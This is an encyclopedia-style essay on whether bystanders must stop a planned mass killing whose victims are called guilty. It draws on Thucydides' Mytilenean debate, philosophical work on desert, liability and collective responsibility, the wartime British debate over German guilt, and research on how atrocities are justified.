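# The duty to stop a planned mass killing when the victims are said to deserve it

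## What is the question, and who is involved?

A mass killing is the deliberate killing of many people whom the killers target as members of a group. Genocide is a narrower term in international law for acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. People who plan such killings often say that the group has brought it on itself through rebellion, crime or sin, and that anyone who steps in is shielding the guilty. When someone who makes that claim has the power to act on it, outsiders face two questions: whether they must try to stop the killing, and whether the victims' guilt, real or alleged, changes what they must do. Philosophers, lawyers, theologians and psychologists have all worked on these questions.

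The citizens of Athens argued over a plan of this kind in 427 BC. Thucydides records the decision, two of the speeches and the outcome in *The Mitylenian Debate*, chapters 36 to 50 of the third book of his *History of the Peloponnesian War*.

### The Mytilenean debate

Mytilene was the leading city of the Aegean island of Lesbos and a privileged ally of Athens, with its own walls and warships. In 428 BC, during Athens' long war with Sparta, it revolted and asked the Spartans for help. The Athenians besieged it. The Spartan fleet was slow to arrive and food ran out, so Salaethus, the Spartan commander in the city, gave the common people heavy armour to attack the besiegers. Thucydides writes that once they had it, they stopped obeying orders. They told the aristocrats to share out whatever food there was, or they would make their own terms with Athens. The men in power feared being left out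 of such a deal, so they joined the common people in surrendering to Paches, the Athenian general. The terms left Athens free to decide the Mytileneans' fate, but Paches promised not to imprison, enslave or kill any of them until their envoys had been to Athens and back.

Paches sent Salaethus to Athens, along with the men he held chiefly responsible for the revolt. The Athenians executed Salaethus at once. Then, in a rage, they voted to kill the other prisoners and every adult man in Mytilene, and to enslave the women and children. A Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to support the rebels, and the Athenians took this as proof that the revolt had been planned long before. They sent a galley to Paches with the order.

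The sentence was harsh but not extraordinary by Greek standards. *Massacre in Magna Graecia* (Schwartz, 2026) cites the historian Pierre Ducrey's count of 100 cities that fell after resisting to the end. The captors enslaved the population in 59 of them, and in 25 of those 59 they also killed the adult men. Athens's change of mind is more surprising. By the next day, Thucydides writes, people regretted condemning a whole city to a fate only the guilty deserved. The Mytilenean envoys and their Athenian friends noticed, and pressed the authorities to hold a second vote.

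Cleon, who had carried the first motion, argued for keeping it. Thucydides calls him the most violent man in Athens, but he gave reasons as well as appealing to anger. He was ready to make allowances for cities that rebelled under compulsion or because they could not bear Athenian rule. But Mytilene had been independent and honoured, and nobody had forced it to revolt, so he called this plain aggression. He held the common people as guilty as the aristocrats, because they could have come over to Athens and had not: "all attacked you without distinction". If willing rebels got off as lightly as forced ones, he said, every ally would revolt on the slightest pretext. He urged the Athenians to remember their fear and pay the Mytileneans back in kind, and he warned that mercy would imply their own rule was wrong: "if they were right in rebelling, you must be wrong in ruling". He claimed that the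 punishment was both just and in Athens' interest. Harris (2013), in *How to Address the Athenian Assembly*, finds close parallels in Athenian courtroom speeches for the appeal to anger, the refusal of pity and the stress on deliberate intent. He argues that Cleon was applying principles of punishment that Athenians generally accepted.

Diodotus, who had also opposed the killing at the first assembly, answered coldly that the assembly was not a court and should consider Athens' interest. However guilty the Mytileneans were, he would not advise killing them unless it helped Athens, and it would not. Rebels always expect to succeed, so heavier penalties do not deter them. If a city faces the same fate whether it surrenders early or late, it will hold out, and Athens will pay for a long siege and capture a ruined city that yields no revenue. The common people in the allied cities were also on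 Athens' side. If the Athenians killed the common people of Mytilene, who had given up the city as soon as they had arms, the common people of the next city to rebel would side with the oligarchs. He proposed that the Athenians calmly try the men Paches had sent and leave the rest alone.

Diodotus saved Mytilene by arguing that a massacre would not serve Athens' interests, and he said that he would have supported one if it did. Harris points out that he also made one appeal to justice, which many modern readers overlook, when he said that killing the people who had handed over the city would be a crime against benefactors. It is uncertain how much of Cleon's or Diodotus' speech was actually delivered. In *The Thucydidean Element in the Speeches of the Mytilenaean Debate*, Luginbill (2006) says that generations of scholars have failed to settle how Thucydides' speeches relate to the originals.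 In *The Character of the Athenian Empire*, de Ste. Croix (1954) thinks that some of them give what the speaker would have said had he been perfectly frank. That would fit how openly Cleon speaks about tyranny and Diodotus about self-interest.

Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second galley set out about a day and a night behind the first. The Mytilenean envoys supplied wine and barley and promised the crew great rewards if they arrived in time, and the men ate at the oars and slept in turns. They met no headwind, and the first crew had not hurried "upon so horrid an errand". Paches had read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived.

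The Athenians still executed the prisoners held at Athens, on Cleon's motion, and Thucydides mentions no trial of the kind that Diodotus had asked for. He puts their number at a little over a thousand, which some scholars doubt. A note in the Loeb edition of Thucydides records the editor Steup's conjecture that the true figure was thirty and that a numeral in the text is wrong, since a thousand prisoners do not fit what Thucydides says a few chapters earlier. The standard Greek text, reproduced in Linder's *Thuk. 3,50,1*, keeps the thousand. Harris also accepts it and thinks the men were probably Mytilene's upper class. If he is right, it is hard to believe that anyone had established each man's guilt, and the merciful decision itself included a mass killing. Athens also pulled down Mytilene's walls, took its ships and divided most of the island into 3,000 lots. It set aside 300 for the gods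 and gave the rest to Athenian shareholders, who drew rent from the Lesbians working the land.

### Planners, executors, targets and bystanders

The planner is whoever decides on the killing and orders it, here the Athenian assembly acting on Cleon's motion. The executors were Paches and his soldiers and, to a lesser degree, the rowers who carried the order. The target group is the people the plan marks for death, here the adult men of Mytilene. The women and children, who faced slavery, were also victims of the plan. A bystander is a person or state that is not a planner, executor or target but could do something about the killing. An intervener is a bystander who acts to stop the killing, by whatever means.

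Methymna, another city on Lesbos, whose land Athens left alone, was close enough to count as a bystander. In Thucydides' telling, though, nobody outside Athens and Mytilene tried to stop the planned massacre. Dissenters in the Athenian assembly stopped it, and most of them had presumably voted for it the day before. A man who has helped to order a massacre and then works to prevent it is undoing his own wrong, so his duty is clear without a theory of rescue. It is harder to say what duty fell on Methymna, or on a citizen who had stayed at home during the first vote.

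The means of stopping a planned mass killing range from speech to force. Diodotus argued and the envoys petitioned. Others in their place might warn the targets in time for them to flee, hide them, or open a border. An executor can refuse, or delay as the first crew did. Governments can cut off money and arms, and in the last resort someone can use force against the executors or the planner. The sacrifice and risk involved rise steeply along this range, so the question "must outsiders stop it?" seldom has a single answer. A citizen may plainly have a duty to speak against a massacre without having a duty to die fighting it. Force also needs its own justification, because the intervener then harms people too.

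### Duty, desert and liability

An act is permitted if it is not wrong to do it, and it is a duty if it is wrong not to do it. For example, you are permitted to give a stranger your umbrella, but you have a duty to return one you borrowed.

Four further terms concern the person who is harmed. Desert is what a person has earned by past conduct, good or bad. A pupil who copies his exam answers deserves to fail. A person is liable to harm when he would not be wronged by a harm needed to avert a threat for which he is responsible. If a man swings a bottle at your head and you can save yourself only by pushing him over, the push does not wrong him. Forfeiture means losing a right through one's own conduct, as a borrower who never returns books loses the right to use the library. A lesser-evil justification is a reason to infringe someone's right because doing so prevents far worse harm. You may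 break down a neighbour's door to reach a child in a fire, but the neighbour still had a right to the door, and you should pay for a new one.

Many philosophers explain liability by forfeiture, meaning that the attacker has lost his usual right against harm. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes, think he never had a right against being stopped in those circumstances. Either way, he differs from the workman in a well-known example, who is killed when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track. The workman has done nothing to lose his right against harm, so harming him can be justified only if the good at stake is much greater than the harm.

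McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes deserving to be killed from being liable to be killed. If someone deserves to be killed, there is a reason to kill her even when it is possible for no one to die, but liability alone gives no such reason. His example is a man whose car breaks down at night near a lonely house. Unknown to him, his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and is thought to be hiding nearby. When he knocks to ask for a telephone, the terrified resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people believe that the visitor may kill the resident if he cannot save himself in any other way. The resident has made a reasonable mistake, however, and does not deserve to be harmed. If he sees his error and drops the knife, there is no longer any ground for harming him, because the threat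 is over. If he deserved to die, there would still be a reason to kill him.

Philosophers disagree about how much fault a person must bear to be liable. On one view only blameworthy attackers are liable, so the resident is not. McMahan requires only moral responsibility, and he counts even a careful driver as liable if his well-kept car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. Critics reply that bad luck in an ordinary activity is not enough to make someone lose his right to life. On either view, liability is still different from desert.

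Cleon's speech mixes desert and liability. "Punish them as they deserve" is a claim of desert. His warning that a spared enemy remains dangerous is closer to a claim of liability. That claim is much weaker, because the city had already surrendered and Athens could remove the danger by tearing down its walls and taking its ships, as it later did. His hope of frightening other allies supports neither claim, because the Mytileneans were not responsible for what those cities might do later.

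### Three separate questions

What a bystander may do depends on which of these claims holds. McMahan maintains that anyone who deserves to be killed is also liable to be killed, and that there is no permissible defence against a harm to which one is liable. If every man in Mytilene had truly deserved to die, an outsider who fought Paches' soldiers on the city's behalf would have lost his justification for doing so. The outsider's position would be different if the planner had a good lesser-evil justification. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war whose raid on a military target will also kill innocent civilians across a neutral border, a side effect proportionate to the good the raid will do. He argues that the civilians keep their rights and may shoot the pilot down, but that disinterested third parties must stay neutral. The case for intervening therefore depends on whether the planner's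 description of the victims is accurate, and on whether desert has the force that planners give it.

Whether the label is true is partly a matter of fact, and at Mytilene it was false of most of the people it covered. De Ste. Croix observes that Thucydides at first describes "the Mytileneans" as revolting, but reveals only near the end that the governing oligarchy had organised the revolt and that the people mutinied as soon as they had proper arms. Cleon complained that the people should have come over sooner, ignoring how lightly armed they had been. Diodotus also slightly misrepresented the facts, since the people had first asked for food and threatened to surrender if they didn't get it.

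If the label is true, whether it affects the duty is a moral question. The prisoners at Athens are a better example of this than the city, because some of them surely had led the revolt. A person can deserve punishment without deserving death, and can deserve a penalty that the executioner has no right to inflict. So a prisoner's guilt does not by itself mean that someone who could save him from execution without trial may let him die.

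The question also includes what a bystander may infer about the authority that gave the order. Cleon thought the second vote proved that a democracy cannot rule an empire, while Diodotus blamed the first on haste and passion. Athens's later conduct is also evidence. *Athens and Melos*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that the city went on to destroy Scione, an ally that had revolted, and then Melos, which had not. Outsiders have reason to distrust what a power says people deserve if it destroys cities whether or not they have committed an offence. But someone already certain that the giver of the order is just, as many readers are of God in the biblical story of Sodom, can instead conclude from the order that the victims must have been guilty.

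## Can a whole group deserve to be destroyed?

Cleon told the Athenians to punish the Mytileneans as they deserved, and he thought this justified killing every man in the city. Anyone who reasons in this way relies on five premises, whether or not he states them:

1. The group did a grave wrong.
2. People who do a wrong that grave deserve to die.
3. What the group deserves, each of its members deserves.
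4. It is permissible to inflict on people what they deserve.
5. The planner is the one entitled to inflict it.

Someone who accepts all five premises has to accept that the planner is permitted to kill the whole group. There is a serious case for each premise on its own. The premise about members matters most, because without it the planner has no claim against anyone who did nothing wrong.

### How a group can do wrong

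People say, often truthfully, that a state invaded its neighbour or that a company poisoned a river. Some philosophers treat such statements as shorthand for what certain individuals did, but Cooper (1968), in *Collective Responsibility*, disagreed. A schoolmaster who says "The Third Form is responsible for my grey hair" may only mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie. But very often the speaker could not name the individuals, and even if he could, a list of names would not mean the same thing as the original statement.

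The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* summarises the philosopher Peter French's distinction between aggregates and organisations. The onlookers at a car accident are an aggregate, and so are all the veterans of the Korean War. If an aggregate does harm, the blame belongs to the individuals in it. An organisation, such as a university or a government, has rules for making decisions and admitting members, and it lasts while its members come and go. French thinks that an organisation can bear blame of its own, which does not divide among its members.

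In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how an organisation's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. Suppose three councillors have agreed to expel a family if, and only if, the family broke the law and the law prescribes expulsion. Anna thinks both things are true. Ben thinks the family broke the law but that the law prescribes a fine. Carla thinks the law prescribes expulsion but that the family is innocent. Two of the three believe the family broke the law, and two believe the law prescribes expulsion. If the council adopts the majority view on each question, it must therefore expel the family, although Ben and Carla both oppose expulsion.

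This is a good defence of the idea that a group can do wrong, but it doesn't help a planner who wants to kill the members. The more clearly the expulsion is the council's own act, the less anyone can infer from it about Ben, and still less about a resident who never sat on the council. The planner could instead mean that the group did wrong because its members did, but then the charge covers only the members who took part. At Mytilene, for example, the governing oligarchy had organised the revolt. Planners are also unreliable judges of what a group has done, because the hostility behind the plan biases their accusations.

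### Does a group's guilt pass to its members?

Some communities accept that everyone must answer for one member's wrong. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose 1968 paper on the subject shaped the later debate, noticed that they tend to be close-knit groups whose members share good and bad fortune. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of clans in harsh parts of central Asia, where survival depends on sticking together. One argument for shared blame is that people take pride in what their nation or family achieved before they were born, so it seems one-sided to disown its crimes.

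Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, rejected collective guilt because he thought nobody is morally responsible for what another person does. Nothing in ethics seemed more certain to him. If guilt spread through a group, one person's choice would make another person morally worse, which he called preposterous, and there would be no difference left between the better and worse people in the group. He also denied that relatives automatically share in each other's achievements. The brother of a gifted musician has no share in the music if he has no ear for it. Family pride makes sense only so far as the same upbringing has probably given us some of the same qualities, or we helped the person who succeeded.

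Lewis thought people believe in shared guilt because they confuse blame with the penalties that institutions impose. A teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish the whole class, and a prime minister may "take the blame" for a colleague's mistake. Sanctions on a nation hurt infants as well as ministers. Lewis conceded that such measures are sometimes necessary, but he denied that they make anyone guilty. In his example, a burglary involves a hardened thief, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance with a grudge who tips them off, someone who covers their escape and a receiver of the stolen goods. "It is not one crime that we have but many," he wrote, and each of the five is responsible for his own part.

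He also held that people are guilty only when they do what they themselves believe is wrong, so a fanatic who massacres a village with a clear conscience would be innocent. Most people will find that harder to accept than collective guilt. But someone can reject this rule and still hold that each person answers only for his own conduct.

Legal scholars have since developed the teacher's reasoning. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) examines the economics of punishing a group known to include innocent people in order to reach the culprit, and describes earlier scholars who praise the practice for making members monitor one another. This benefit may justify a fine or curfew announced in advance, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that canceling a whole ship's shore leave in the US Navy usually results in bad morale. It cannot justify killing the group,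 because dead people cannot monitor each other or hand anyone over. The argument also rests on usefulness, so it gives no reason to think the innocent members deserve punishment.

Feinberg described four ways of holding a group liable:

- **Liability without fault.** Everyone pays for what some members did, as in the clan.
- **A common fault.** Every member has the same failing, but only some of them do harm. If all the guests at a party drive home drunk and one of them hits a pedestrian, they share the fault, but only he is guilty of the injury.
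- **A joint act.** Every member contributes to the harm, as in a gang where each has a role.
- **A fault of the organisation.** The group's structure or decision is at fault in a way that does not divide among its members.

Only liability without fault applies to people who did nothing wrong, and Feinberg did not think that it made them guilty. In *Collective Responsibility*, her reply to him, Arendt (1987), a political theorist who had fled the Nazis, agreed that people can be liable for things they have not done, but insisted that guilt "always singles out". In an earlier lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she described innocent Germans after the war assuring each other how guilty they felt, while very few of the criminals showed any remorse. "Where all are guilty, no one is," she said. She still thought that each generation inherits a political responsibility for what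 its nation has done, by which she meant the task of putting things right.

Her former teacher Karl Jaspers had worked out a similar division in lectures to German students just after the war. *The Question of German Guilt* (1946) separates four kinds of guilt according to who may judge each one. Courts judge criminal guilt, which belongs to individuals who broke definite laws. Political guilt falls on all the citizens of a state, including those who opposed the government. The victor in a war decides the consequences, and the citizens bear them through reparations or the loss of political power. A person's own conscience judges moral guilt, with help from friends who care about him. God alone judges metaphysical guilt, which a person bears if he failed to do everything he could against crimes he knew about. Jaspers thought it nonsense to charge a whole people with a crime, and compared such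 a charge to the old accusation that "the Jews" killed Jesus.

Karl Jaspers wrote that the consequences of political guilt after a war may include the extermination of the losers. He was describing what victors have the power to do, so the remark doesn't justify a planned mass killing, though it could seem to. He contrasted this power with right, and he hoped that victors would bind themselves to right.

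Several later philosophers have extended responsibility for a group's wrong to more people, though they had blame or the cost of repair in mind. Virginia Held describes three strangers who find a man bleeding in a collapsed building and fail to organise themselves in time to help him. She holds the three responsible as a group. Larry May thinks that someone whose attitudes feed a racist climate shares responsibility for racist attacks, even if he takes no part in them. Michael Zimmerman holds every willing participant in a joint crime fully responsible, however many others join in. Avia Pasternak argues that citizens who willingly take part in their state can owe a share of the cost of its wrongs, while people whom a dictatorship has simply enrolled as citizens may owe nothing. Radenovic (2024), answering Held, thinks that the concept of collective responsibility lends itself to abuses far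 greater than the benefits Held sees in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports that almost everyone writing on the subject accepts collective responsibility as a sum of what individuals did, but that they disagree about whether a group can also bear responsibility beyond that sum. Neither view supports a planner's claim that the whole group deserves to be killed, because people who contributed nothing bear no responsibility on the first view, and the group's responsibility does not pass to its members on the second. Marion Smiley defines collective moral responsibility in this second way in *From Moral Agency to Collective*.

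### A town of 1,000 people

Suppose the council of a town of 1,000 people orders a raid on a neighbouring village. Three hundred adults, including the councillors, take part and kill many of the villagers. Another 400 adults take no part, and the remaining 300 inhabitants are children.

| View | Who answers for the raid, and how | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Each participant, for his own part | 300 at most |
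| Zimmerman | Each participant, in full, unless someone forced him | Up to 300 |
| Jaspers | Participants, in a criminal court; all citizens, through reparations | 300 tried, 700 paying |
| Arendt | Participants are guilty; the whole town carries political responsibility | 300 guilty |
| French | The town as an organisation, besides any individuals at fault | None merely for belonging |
| May | Participants, and others who encouraged the raid or could have organised against it | 300 to 700, in different degrees |
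| Pasternak | Willing citizens, by sharing the cost | Up to 700 paying |
| Feinberg's liability without fault | Everyone, whether at fault or not | 1,000 |

Only Feinberg's liability without fault allows a punishment aimed at every inhabitant, and he explained it by saying that members voluntarily accept the arrangement. The 300 children cannot have accepted it. The 400 adults have accepted it only if the town lives by such a custom, and even then they have agreed to share a burden, not to die. A fine on the town as an organisation would also cost innocent people something, but only as a side effect of punishing the town, and that side effect gives nobody a reason to kill them.

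If a planner kills everyone in the town, seven in ten of the dead will have taken no part in the raid. He may say that the 400 adults could have stopped it. That is a real accusation, but failing to prevent a killing is a lesser wrong than killing. The accusation also has to be true of each adult. One may have known nothing, and another may have begged the council to call the raid off. Lewis asks what anyone could reasonably have expected of each person in their situation, and the answers will differ across 400 people.

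No such accusation fits the children. Planners who include them often say that they will grow up to take revenge, but nobody deserves punishment for what he has not yet done. The prediction does not make the children liable to harm either, because a small child is not responsible for any threat. Abraham, pleading for Sodom, asked God to spare the whole city for the sake of fifty innocent people, and then for as few as ten.

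### From deserving death to killing

The planner might now agree to spare the 700 and kill only the 300 who took part. This position is much stronger, and some major thinkers would support it. Kant held that a murderer must die. He imagined a people about to disband and leave its island, and said that it should first execute the last murderer in its prison, so that everyone receives what his deeds are worth. John Locke thought that those who fight in an unjust war may justly be killed, although he wanted the victor to leave their property to their wives and children. Lewis replied that losing a husband or father may hurt a family far more than losing its property, so even executing the guilty also harms the innocent.

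Proportion alone does not justify the death penalty. It requires heavier penalties for worse crimes, and a scale that ends in life imprisonment can meet that requirement as well as one that ends in execution. To justify execution, Kant also needs the rule that a punishment should resemble the crime, and few people want to apply that rule to torture or rape. Some of the 300 killed and others held the horses, so if death is the right penalty for the killers, the others should presumably get something less.

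Abolitionists who believe that nobody deserves death have two main arguments. One is that a person keeps his right to life whatever crime he commits, because he has it simply as a human being. The other is that wrongdoing never makes suffering good in itself. Lewis thought that guilt was real but rejected the view that punishment should repay it. Their opponents point to the worst cases. Arendt found that none of the usual reasons for punishment fitted Nazi murderers. They were hardly likely to offend again or to improve in prison, their trials would deter few people in such extraordinary circumstances, and no retribution could match the size of the crime. Yet she found it intolerable to let people who had murdered thousands go free. Her reaction is a good reason to think that they deserve severe punishment, but a weaker reason to think that they deserve death, since a life sentence does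 not let them go free.

An opponent of the death penalty can also grant that the organiser of a massacre deserves to die and still deny that anyone may kill him. People often deserve things that others have no right to inflict. A man who has been cruel to his family all his life may deserve a lonely old age, but his neighbours would be wrong to drive away his remaining friends. Desert is at most one reason for acting, and other reasons, such as the risk of executing the wrong person, may outweigh it.

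That risk is very high in a mass killing. In the town, 300 of the 700 adults took part in the raid, so a soldier who shoots an adult at random will probably shoot someone who did not. A fair trial would separate the participants from the others, and the killers from those who acted under threat. Jaspers wrote that an accused person can draw distinctions, bring facts, appeal to law and human rights, and challenge the judge. People marked for death as a group can do none of this. So even a firm supporter of the death penalty has a reason to stop the killing of the 300, because nobody has established who they are or what each did.

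The planner must also be entitled to punish the victims. The best argument that he is comes from Locke, who held that where there is no common government, anyone may punish an offence against natural law, since otherwise nobody could enforce it. A ruler with no court above him might claim this right against a hostile town. But Locke limited the punishment to what calm reason and conscience find proportionate. He also thought people judge badly in their own cause, and gave this as a reason for having governments. The planner of a mass killing usually judges in his own cause, since he is also the accuser and the injured party.

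The person who claims to be punishing the group may also have done the same things himself. A government that has just burned villages has no standing to execute the people of a town for burning a village. This does not make the raiders innocent, and somebody else may still have the right to try them.

Many Germans raised some of these objections to the Allied trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, complaining that the victors were judging the defeated and ignoring their own crimes. Jaspers conceded that the court rested on military victory and that political necessity limited what it could discuss. But he defended it as a step from power towards law, because it charged particular men with particular crimes, and the American prosecutor had expressly said that he was not accusing the whole German people. In Jaspers's view, a victor becomes a judge only when he stops fighting the enemy and confines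 himself to proving crimes.

### Vansittart, Gollancz and the word "destroy"

During the war, the British argued about whether the whole German people were guilty. Robert Vansittart, who had been the most senior official at the Foreign Office for most of the 1930s, gave seven BBC broadcasts on the subject in December 1940 and then published them as a pamphlet called *Black Record*. Worm and Gerber say half a million copies were printed very quickly. In a February 1941 diary entry, quoted in Hurst's *Vansittart's "hate Germany" pamphlets*, George Orwell wrote that people increasingly disagreed about whether they were fighting the Nazis or the German people.

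Vansittart argued in a pamphlet that aggression ran through German history and that Hitler was its latest product. Olivas notes in *Casting Light on Vanittartism*, a student's study of the pamphlet and its reception, that Vansittart rejected the idea that all Germans were inherently bad, but thought the good ones had had little effect. The historian G. P. Gooch called the pamphlet an eloquent but one-sided speech for the prosecution (quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Pamphlet Review*, 1941). Heinrich Fraenkel, a German exile in Britain, answered Vansittart with election results. Hitler's party won 13 million votes in July 1932, about 37 per cent of those cast, and two million fewer that November.

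The publisher Victor Gollancz replied in his book *Shall our children live or die?* (1942). He returned to the question in 1945, when the British public learned what the Allies had found at the Buchenwald concentration camp. He pointed out that many of the Nazis' prisoners were Germans and that terror had silenced many other Germans. He added that the British, who lived in a democracy and risked far less by speaking out, had done little to save the Jews.

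The two sides debated the question in the House of Lords on 10 March 1943 (Hansard 1943). George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, asked the government to distinguish between Germany and the Hitlerite State, as Stalin had. Stalin had quoted a threat by Hitler to destroy Russia so that it could never rise again, and had replied that it was impossible to destroy Germany, but that "the Hitlerite State can and should be destroyed".

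Ending an organisation is different from killing the people in it. The victors can dissolve a party or disband an army, and its members hand in their cards or weapons and go home alive. A planner who has given good reasons for destroying an enemy organisation can then use "destroy" to mean killing people, and his listeners may not notice that he has given no reason for that. Lord Simon, who replied for the government, used one word for both in a single speech. He condemned the Nazis for "the deliberate extermination of jewish communities" and said that the Allies were pledged to exterminate the Nazi system, but he took care to say that the German people were not doomed along with it.

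The distinction is harder to apply to a people, which is neither an organisation nor a list of individuals. A government could end a people without killing anyone, by scattering its members and bringing up their children in another language and religion. May (2010) asks what harm this destruction does apart from any deaths. Most people would see a harm in it that is absent when a government dissolves a criminal party.

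Vansittart told the Lords that he did not want to destroy Germany either, except "utterly and forever as a military power". He quoted with approval a professor who held that nations bear a "collective and continuing responsibility" for what their leaders do, and he mocked the idea that there were enough good Germans to matter. Few mainstream public figures in Britain came closer to saying that the guilt of a state passes to its people. Yet Olivas describes his remedy as strict occupation and re-education. The collective responsibility he endorsed was much like the political guilt that Jaspers later described, for which citizens owe reparations and lose power. To justify killing Germans, he would also have had to claim that each of them deserved to die, and he did not.

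Both sides also argued about how many Germans had opposed the regime, which would not have mattered if they believed that a nation is guilty simply as a nation. Bell cited the mass arrests, the illegal leaflets, and the sermons in which Bishop von Galen of Münster had denounced the Gestapo in 1941. Lord Faringdon added that nobody sets up an Inquisition where there are no heretics, so the size of Hitler's secret police showed the size of the opposition. Vansittart said that hardly anyone in Germany had protested against slavery and atrocity. Lord Simon took a middle position. He wished more Germans had spoken out, as people in the occupied countries had, and said their responsibility grew the longer they tolerated the regime. But he promised that Britain would never take revenge through mass reprisals on the general population, and would punish the guilty by "the methods of justice".

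Those who distinguished a regime from its people did not always act on the distinction. Vansittart told the House of Lords that the Tsar had only talked of moving the German colonists on the Volga, whose ancestors had settled there in the eighteenth century, but that Stalin had acted. In 1941 Stalin deported the entire community to Siberia and Central Asia, months before he told the world that Hitler's clique and the German people were different things.

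Bell later used this distinction to criticise his own government. Church Times (2023) recounts his 1944 speech to the Lords against the bombing of German cities, in which he described the destruction and loss of life in Hamburg and Berlin. He said ministers had accepted the difference between Germany and the Hitlerite State, so he did not believe they wanted to annihilate Germany. Several peers rebuked him, and the raids continued until the last weeks of the war.

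## How do groups come to be seen as deserving destruction?

Most people who believe that a whole group deserves to die heard the claim from someone they trust, and few have worked through the premises that would justify the killing. Leader Maynard (2014), a political scientist who compares what leaders, killers and their supporters say about mass killings, identified six recurring justifications in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*. He calls them mechanisms because he thinks they help cause the killing.

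### Six ways to justify a massacre

Dehumanisation, guilt-attribution and threat-construction are ways of describing the victims. Dehumanisation portrays them as less than human. Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the German forces that destroyed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia, declared that "No war may be conducted humanely against nonhumans". Such talk leads killers to think they owe the victims nothing. It also arouses disgust and supplies euphemisms such as "cleansing".

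Guilt-attribution is the accusation that the victims have committed great crimes, which makes killing them look like punishment. A former member of a Nazi police battalion that shot Jews testified that he had believed "the propaganda that all Jews were criminals" and had caused Germany's decline, and that it therefore never entered his mind to disobey. Hutu killers in Rwanda likewise recalled blaming all Tutsis for their troubles. Leader Maynard observes that clear proof of the victims' guilt is typically unavailable, so the belief rests on rumour, repeated anecdotes and the word of authorities. People need not be unusually gullible to accept it, since nearly everyone relies on others for nearly everything they know about politics. Many can come to accept a claim without any evidence because "everybody says" it.

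Threat-construction presents harmless people as dangerous, which makes killing them look like self-defence. A Rwandan army memorandum warned of extremist Tutsi "inside or outside the country" who wanted to retake power by any means, including arms.

The other three mechanisms concern the killers. Deagentification is Leader Maynard's word for the idea that nobody really chose the killing. Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary, said that the struggle for existence goes on "whether we like it or not", as if the Nazis were obeying a law of nature. Virtuetalk presents killing as proof of good character and reluctance as weakness. Bolsheviks in Stalin's Russia were told to "Throw your bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window" and to beat down the "kulak agent", a kulak being a peasant whom the regime classed as rich. Future-bias means weighing certain deaths now against enormous benefits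 later, without allowing for the chance that the benefits will never come. One Soviet citizen remembered being convinced that the Five Year Plans would create a Communist society and being "ready for any sacrifice".

A single passage can combine several of these justifications. Leader Maynard, in *When is speech dangerous?*, quotes a July 1945 article in which Colonel Harry F. Cunningham of the US Fifth Air Force defended the bombing of Japanese cities. "We military men do not pull punches" is virtuetalk, and Cunningham's promise of "an enduring Peace" appeals to the future. Leader Maynard thinks the Allied bombing of cities was brutal and unjustified, though not morally akin to the Holocaust. He includes the example to show that liberal states use these justifications too.

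*Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) still lists six ideas but revises them. Threat and guilt now come first. Dehumanisation becomes the broader claim that the victims share no common identity with the killers' community, which also covers a planner who admits that the victims are human but calls them foreigners. Deagentification becomes the denial that any alternative exists. Virtuetalk becomes praise of violence as dutiful, tough and soldierly, and future-bias becomes the promise of great strategic benefits.

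The book also changes the explanation behind the list, as Leader Maynard now traces mass killing to familiar ideas about security, crime and punishment that "hardliners" have pushed to an extreme. Many other scholars trace it to utopian plans or extraordinary hatred. If he is right, accusing a group of crimes is especially dangerous because it sounds respectable, and people who would reject a call to hate their neighbours may listen to a call to punish them.

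### Pressure, gain or belief

Other scholars think these justifications explain little. Rationalist theories hold that governments and armed groups kill civilians when they expect it to help them win a war, keep power or gain wealth. Situationist theories hold that orders, bureaucratic routine and the example of comrades can bring almost anyone to kill. On both views, the accusation against the victims is mostly an excuse. Some evidence supports these views, since few killers are fanatics and many have mixed motives, including a desire to advance their careers or fit in.

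Leader Maynard accepts that pressure and self-interest matter but denies that they are enough to explain mass killing. Coercion explains only a small minority of killers, and not the leaders who decide on the killing. Self-interest explains less than it seems to, because mass killing often harms the people who order it. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded. In Guatemala, massacres of Maya communities drove many Maya to join the guerrillas whom the army was fighting.

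His comparison of empires in the First World War is more telling. The Ottoman government feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, and it killed Armenians on a vast scale, although the great majority had not collaborated with anyone. Other European empires had similar fears about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them. He argues that the difference lay in what Ottoman leaders believed about Armenians and the empire's security.

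People need not believe an accusation deeply for it to have this effect. Some are convinced, some half accept the story, and others repeat it because everyone around them does. Social pressure pushes all of them, but the accusation determines whom they attack. Before and after the 2017 mass expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, Buddhists with no personal stake in the region described Muslims as thieves and killers. The administrator of one "Muslim-free" village called Muslims violent, acknowledged he had never met one, and thanked Facebook for "the true information".

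Leader Maynard infers this from historical cases and does not claim to prove it. His four main case studies are all mass killings that took place, so they cannot show how often similar accusations lead to no killing. The dispute over killers' motives matters less to a bystander judging the victims than to a historian. If the killers act from pressure or greed, their willingness to kill is no evidence that the victims are guilty, and it is still poor evidence if they sincerely believe an accusation that came from rumour and propaganda.

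### Do killers think their victims are human?

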